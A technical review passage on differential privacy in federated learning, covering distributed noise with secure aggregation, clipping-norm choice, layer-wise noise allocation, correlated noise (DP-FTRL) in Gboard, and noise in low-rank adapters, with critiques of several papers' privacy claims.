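When clients add noise locally, the noise in the average is $\sqrt K$ times as large as when a trusted server adds it once. Distributed differential privacy, as *DisAgg* (2026) defines it, removes this difference. Each client adds only a share of the noise, and a cryptographic protocol lets the server see only the sum. $K$ independent Gaussian shares of variance $\sigma^2/K$ add up to Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In the earlier example with 1,000 clients and σ = 9.7, the noise each client adds falls from a scale of 9.7 to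 0.31, and the noise in the average falls from 0.31 to 0.0097.

A single share gives little protection. If the server could read one upload with noise of scale 0.31 and a clipping norm of 1, the exact Gaussian relation would give an ε of about 19 at δ = $10^{-5}$. Privacy therefore depends on secure aggregation. In the most common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its upload and the other subtracts. Each upload then looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum.

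If a phone loses its connection halfway through, its masks no longer cancel. The other clients can help the server remove them, but a dishonest server could falsely report a client as missing and unmask its upload. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), some protocols prevent this by giving each client two masks and letting the server recover only one.

When clients drop out, their shares of the noise are also missing from the total. *DP-Hype* (2025), a method for choosing training settings privately, compensates by having each client divide the noise variance by the smallest number of clients expected to remain. To tolerate 20% dropouts, clients each add noise with variance $\sigma^2/(0.8K)$. If nobody drops out, the total noise scale is 12% higher than necessary. The same allowance covers clients that collude with the server, since they know their own shares and can subtract them.

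Secure aggregation works on integers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so clients have to round their updates. Ordinary Gaussian noise doesn't fit this arithmetic. In *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) use an integer version instead. Their system essentially matched the accuracy of central noise with fewer than 16 bits per value.

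#### What the server can no longer check

The server can't use any rule that inspects individual updates, such as Robust-HDP, WinFLoRA, Krum, the median or a loss test on each model, so it loses its protection against faults. It can't detect that a client used a variance as a standard deviation and added ten times too much noise, that a client added no noise, or that a client sent an update a hundred times longer than the clipping norm.

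Secure aggregation reduces the noise only if clients divide the required noise among themselves. In DDP-SA, Wei and colleagues' 2026 system for distributed privacy and secure aggregation, each client adds the full local dose of Laplace noise and then splits its upload into random pieces for several intermediate servers. The formal ε and the noise in the sum are therefore the same as with local noise alone. On a toy regression with three parameters, Wei and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.967 for DDP-SA and 0.936 for local noise alone. The two methods should produce the same sums to the tenth decimal place, so the difference must come from chance or from some other difference between the runs. With three intermediate servers, each DDP-SA client sent three times as many numbers, and training took 203 minutes to converge instead of 172.

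### Choosing the clipping norm

The noise needed for a given privacy level is proportional to the clipping norm $S$. While $S$ is larger than the norm of every update, lowering it reduces the noise without changing the updates. Once $S is smaller than the norm of every update, lowering it further shrinks the updates and the noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. The only effect is a smaller step, which a higher server learning rate can undo. This probably explains why *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which trains models for Google's phone keyboard, found that accuracy was relatively insensitive to the clipping norm, especially when the server learning rate was tuned with it.

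Clipping also distorts the average, because it shortens long updates more than short ones. Suppose two clients' updates change a parameter by +3 and −1. Their average is +1, but clipping to a norm of 1 makes them +1 and −1, which average to 0.

Adaptive clipping is meant to keep the clipping norm close to the typical update length during training. In the version that Xu and colleagues used, each client reports one bit indicating whether its update was shorter than the current norm. The server adds noise to the count of these bits and adjusts the norm so that about half of the updates are shorter. The count uses little of the privacy budget. With 6,500 clients per round, a noise multiplier of 7 and their setting for the noise on the count, the noise on the model has to rise by less than 0.01%.

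However, a fixed norm gave equal or slightly better accuracy on their tasks. With adaptive clipping, the German next-word model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. The British English run avoided this by starting from a small norm, and the level where its estimate settled led them to fix the norm at 5. They used adaptive clipping mainly to find a good fixed norm.

#### Two adaptive methods from 2026

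Wang and colleagues, whose server weights clients by their F1 scores, set the next round's clipping norm to the median length of the uploaded updates. Without this step, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.7% to 87.8% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The uploads already contain noise, so taking their median doesn't weaken privacy, but the server has to receive each one separately.

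The rule as written is flawed because the clients clip gradients, while the server measures whole updates, which have already been multiplied by the learning rate. Without noise, an average client's update after 79 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 could be at most 0.79 times the clipping norm, so the norm would shrink every round until it reached its lower limit. With noise, even a single step adds a vector of length $\eta zS\sqrt d$ to the update, which at $z=1$ is longer than $S$ for any model with more than 10,000 parameters. The noise alone would then make the norm grow every round.

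*An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam, 2026) extends DDP-SA in a way that is compatible with secure aggregation. In each round, each client sets its own clipping norm for each layer to the median length of its single-record gradients. On the same toy regression, $R^2$ rose from 0.967 to 0.9996.

The client computes that median from private data without adding noise to it, so one record can change the noise scale, and the stated ε doesn't account for this. The task also favours the method. Every label is exactly $x_1+x_2+1$, so all gradients, and therefore the noise, approach zero as the model improves. On real data, which no model fits perfectly, many single-record gradients would stay large. The privacy setting of ε = 0.1 applies to one round and one layer. Over 2,270 rounds it adds up to 227, or to about 47 with a tighter composition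 rule and δ = $10^{-5}$.

### Putting the noise in the right layers

Noise harms some layers more than others, so a client might add less noise to the layers it harms most. In *LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026), each client handles every layer separately after local training.

1. If the layer's weights have a total length below a threshold, the client uploads the layer without noise.
2. Otherwise, it turns the layer's local and global weights into two probability distributions and measures how far apart they are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
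3. It adds Gaussian noise whose scale is inversely proportional to that divergence, up to a cap.

Across five comparisons, LaDP-FL added an average of 46% less noise than earlier methods, ranging from 69% less than uniform noise to 1.2% less than Sensitive DP. The table compares some accuracies for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.2 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.5 |
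|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 58.35% | 70.59% | 1.23% | 22.13% |
| Sensitive DP | 64.43% | 84.68% | 2.87% | 35.57% |
| AdapLDP | 73.90% | 88.39% | 12.04% | 39.26% |
| LaDP-FL | 77.82% | 90.06% | 15.69% | 40.38% |

The paper's main accuracy gain of 103% is an average of relative improvements, and it depends heavily on baselines near chance level, such as 1.23% on CIFAR-100. The gain over AdapLDP is one to four points. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2, LaDP-FL beat Sensitive DP by 13 points while adding 14% more noise, so less noise can't explain that result.

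The privacy claim does not hold. A layer uploaded without noise still depends on the client's data, and no finite ε covers it, however small its weights are. The noise scale in the other layers also depends on private weights. Even for a fully noisy upload, the stated ε and δ cover only one round. A typical client took part in 40 rounds, so ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02 per round add up to 8 and 0.8. A mechanism with δ = 0.8 can completely expose a client's data most of the time.

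The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with the noise formula. At ε = 0.2, with the paper's learning rate, gradient limit and two local passes, the formula requires noise of scale at least 57 on every parameter of a selected layer. Averaging over ten clients reduces this to about 18, but typical starting weights in ResNet18 are between 0.02 and 0.12. A network with that much noise in its important layers could not reach 78% accuracy. Either the runs used far less noise than the formula requires, or most layers received none.

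#### An allocation that keeps the guarantee

A client can still vary the noise between layers if every layer gets some and the allocation doesn't depend on private data. Suppose it clips layer $l$ to length $S_l$ and adds noise of scale $\sigma_l$. The privacy loss then depends on $\sum_l S_l^2/\sigma_l^2$, and the expected rise in the loss is about $\frac12\sum_l\sigma_l^2\,\mathrm{tr}H_l$, where $\mathrm{tr}H_l$ is the layer's share of the curvature. Minimising the rise at a fixed privacy loss gives

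$$\sigma_l^2\propto\frac{S_l}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}H_l}}.$$

If two layers have the same clipping norm and traces of 100 and 1, the more sensitive layer should get a tenth of the other's noise variance. This raises the loss 40% less than equal noise does. The server could estimate the traces from public data or from the current global model, which is already private.

### Rounding error as privacy noise

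Clients usually round their updates to save bandwidth, and the rounding error adds to the privacy noise. Rounding to a grid with spacing σ raises the total variance by 8%, and a spacing of 3σ raises it by 75%. CEPAM, which Shiu and Ling applied to gradients, instead uses the rounding error as the Gaussian noise.

*Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Ling, Shiu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works. The client and server use a shared random seed to draw the same grid spacing and random offset. The client subtracts the offset from its value, rounds the result to the grid and sends it. The server then adds the offset back. For a given spacing, the error is uniform and independent of the value. A Gaussian distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions of different widths, so drawing the spacing from the right distribution makes the error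 exactly Gaussian. For a single parameter, the spacing is $2\sigma\sqrt U$, where $U$ follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

In their MNIST experiments with 30 clients and σ = 0.001, a convolutional network reached 92.7% accuracy with the one-dimensional version of CEPAM and 91.8% with ordinary Gaussian noise, with or without rounding afterward. Avoiding the extra rounding error therefore doesn't explain CEPAM's lead. Clipping may be responsible, as it may be in Shiu and Ling's later experiments.

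The privacy guarantee was weak, with ε = 1.45 for one round and δ = 0.025, higher than the δ of 0.015 in the later experiments. A version with Laplace noise had ε = 29,995, which gives practically no protection.

CEPAM requires a trusted server, because anyone who knows the seed knows the grid spacing and can narrow the client's true value to a known interval. Secure aggregation would hide the separate values, but it can't simply add up CEPAM's messages, because each client rounds to a grid with a different random spacing. The discrete Gaussian method also combines rounding with privacy noise, but it works with secure aggregation.

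### Noise that cancels over rounds

Noise from one round stays in the model until training corrects it. A server that stores the noise it added can subtract part of it in the next round. *Differentially Private Online Federated Learning with Correlated Noise* (2024) writes the noise in each round as the difference between two successive noise terms, so most of the noise cancels in the sum over rounds.

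The model with one parameter and a quadratic loss shows how much this can gain. Suppose the noise in round $t$ is $n^t-\lambda n^{t-1}$, where the $n^t$ are independent draws and λ is the fraction of the old noise that the server subtracts. An observer who sees every round can undo the subtraction by adding λ times the previous reconstructed value to each output. That leaves only the noise $n^t$, but a client's update now appears in several reconstructed values, with lengths $S,\lambda S,\lambda^2S$ and so on. Its total length is $S/\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$, so the variance of $n^t$ has to rise by a factor of $1/(1-\lambda^2)$. If independent noise of variance $v$ would give the required privacy, the error floor becomes

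$$V_\infty=\frac{v}{1-\lambda^2}\left(1+\frac{(\rho-\lambda)^2}{1-\rho^2}\right),$$

where ρ is the fraction of the error that remains after one round of training. For ρ = 0.99, independent noise (λ = 0) gives a floor of $50v$, and λ = 0.87 lowers it to $7.1v$. The server adds more fresh noise in each round, but much less of it stays in the model.

This calculation assumes that each client takes part once. It still nearly holds for a client that returns after 100 rounds, because by then the client's earlier contribution has faded almost completely from the reconstructed values. But if a client takes part in every round, its contributions can add up to a length of $S/(1-\lambda)$ in each reconstructed value. The same λ = 0.87 would then raise the floor to $102v$, twice its level with independent noise. Correlated noise therefore works better for millions of phones that each take part occasionally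 than for five hospitals that take part in every round.

#### Matrix factorisation

The general method is called DP-FTRL, for differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader. Let row $t$ of a matrix $X$ be the sum of the clipped updates in round $t$, and let $A$ be the matrix with ones on and below the diagonal. The rows of $AX$ are then running totals of the updates, which determine the model after each round. The server chooses matrices $B$ and $C$ with $A=BC$ and adds independent noise $Z$ to $CX$. The result is

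$$B(CX+Z)=A(X+C^{-1}Z).$$

The noise added in round $t$ is therefore row $t$ of $C^{-1}Z$, and negative entries in $C^{-1}$ cancel noise from earlier rounds. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the noise is independent, as in DP-FedAvg. The scheme above has ones on the diagonal of $C^{-1}$ and −λ just below it. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) analyses the long-run behaviour of such schemes.

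Three ways of choosing $C$ have been used on phones. Tree aggregation adds noise to the sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds and builds each running total from a few blocks. BandMF optimises $C$ numerically, with non-zero entries only in a band near the diagonal. It adds the least noise, but it needs good advance estimates of the number of rounds and of the gap between a client's appearances. It also has to store one noise vector for every diagonal in the band, which takes about 10 gigabytes for a model with 6.4 million parameters and a band of 400.

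*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) proposes buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) matrices. With these, the server keeps only about four running totals of past noise that give older noise less weight. The totals take up around 100 megabytes for the same model. In simulations and on four keyboard tasks, BLT came close to BandMF in privacy and accuracy and did better than tree aggregation.

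#### The Gboard deployments

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the main deployment of correlated noise in federated learning. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Noise Generation for Streaming Differential Privacy* (2024) reports that all of Gboard's next-word models on Android are trained with DP-FTRL. One reason is that phones join only while charging and on an unmetered network, so the server can't pick them uniformly at random and Google can't claim the extra privacy that random selection gives DP-FedAvg. DP-FTRL needs only a minimum number of rounds between a phone's appearances, which a timer on the phone enforces.

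Xu and colleagues trained more than twenty language models with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. The models have client-level zero-concentrated differential privacy with ρ between 0.2 and 2. The standard conversion gives an ε between about 3.2 and 11.6 at δ = $10^{-5}$, and the guarantees at the upper end of that range are weak.

Much of the privacy comes from the number of phones. On more than three tasks, 500 phones per round with a noise multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same final accuracy as 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7. Both settings leave the same noise in the average, so the larger group allows a multiplier 13 times as high but takes 13 times as much computation. Larger groups also need each phone more often. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, a phone has to participate again after about 153 rounds on average, which makes strong privacy hard to achieve over 3,000 rounds.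 Pretraining on public web text saved around 1,000 rounds.

Better matrices helped further. McMahan and colleagues report that, for one production model with all other settings unchanged, replacing tree aggregation with BandMF reduced ρ from 0.52 to 0.24, which lowers ε from about 5.4 to 3.6. The server could instead have kept the original privacy level and cut its noise scale by about a third.

#### Who remembers the noise

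Correlated noise normally needs a trusted party, because someone has to know the earlier noise to subtract it. Two of the Gboard models used secure aggregation, but the server still added the noise to the sum, so users had to trust the server to do this. If each phone added its own share of the noise, most of the phones that created the earlier noise would be absent when it was time to cancel it.

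*Secure Stateful Aggregation* (2024) addresses this with a protocol that stores vectors between rounds and reveals only chosen combinations of them, with added noise. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) relies on trusted hardware instead. It also points out that the rounds are no longer separate private releases, so the privacy analysis has to treat the whole training run as a single release.

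### Training fewer parameters

A model with fewer parameters receives less total noise. Wang and colleagues use a learned projection to reduce the number of channels in their image network. Removing the projection lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 73.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.7% to 81.7% on SVHN. However, they changed the architecture at the same time and report no run without noise, so the projection may help for reasons other than noise tolerance.

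For large language models, low-rank adapters reduce the number far more. A weight matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has about 4.2 million entries. An adapter $BA$ of rank 16, as in WinFLoRA, has 65,536, which makes the noise vector eight times shorter at the same noise scale. The disadvantage is that the model uses the product of the two matrices. If noise $N_1$ remains in $B$ and $N_2$ in $A$ after averaging, the model gets

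$$(B+N_1)(A+N_2)=BA+N_1A+BN_2+N_1N_2.$$

$N_1A$ and $BN_2$ grow in proportion to σ, but $N_1N_2$ grows with σ². The table shows the standard deviation that each term adds to an entry of the weight matrix, assuming the entries typically have a size of 0.022 in $A$ and 0.01 in $B$. An entry of $BA$ would then be around 0.0009.

| Error term | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $N_1A$ | 0.0009 | 0.009 |
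| $BN_2$ | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| $N_1N_2$ | 0.0004 | 0.040 |
| All three together | 0.0010 | 0.041 |

FFA-LoRA, a variant of low-rank adaptation for federated learning, avoids multiplying two noise terms by freezing $A$ at random starting values that all clients share. Clients train and upload only $B$, so the only error left is $N_1A$. In the example, this reduces the error by about 16% at σ = 0.01 and by nearly 80% at σ = 0.1. Freezing $A$ also halves the number of uploaded parameters.

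Freezing $A$ also solves a problem with FedIT, which averages the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately even though the product of the averages differs from the average of the products. The server could instead multiply each client's matrices before averaging, but this leaves more of the $N_1N_2$ noise and is incompatible with secure aggregation. When all clients share the same $A$, both methods give the same result, so the server needs only the sum of the $B$ matrices.

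Freezing $A$ makes the adapter less flexible, because it can respond only to 16 fixed, random combinations of the layer's 2,048 inputs. Clients could instead alternate between the matrices, training $B$ in one round and $A$ in the next. Each round would then add noise to only one matrix, and clients could adjust that matrix to the noisy version of the other.

### Training for flat minima

If training finds a flatter region of the loss, where the trace of the Hessian is half as large, the standard deviation of the noise can be $\sqrt2$ times as large for the same expected rise in the loss.

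DP-FedSAM uses sharpness-aware minimisation to find flat regions of the loss surface. Before each step, the client moves a short distance in the direction that raises its loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to its starting point and takes the step using that gradient. This steers training away from narrow valleys but requires two gradient computations per step.

DP-FedSAM had mixed results in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. It was the most accurate of their five baselines on CIFAR-10, with 74.2% against 70.7% for the next best. It reached 78.6% on SVHN, well below the best baseline's 88.0%, and 57.7% on STL-10, another set of photographs, where the best baseline reached 62.3%.

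The extra gradient does not weaken the privacy guarantee when the client clips and adds noise only to its finished update, because the clipping norm limits the client's influence regardless of how it trained. A client that adds noise at every gradient step has to protect both gradients, so it needs more noise for the same ε.
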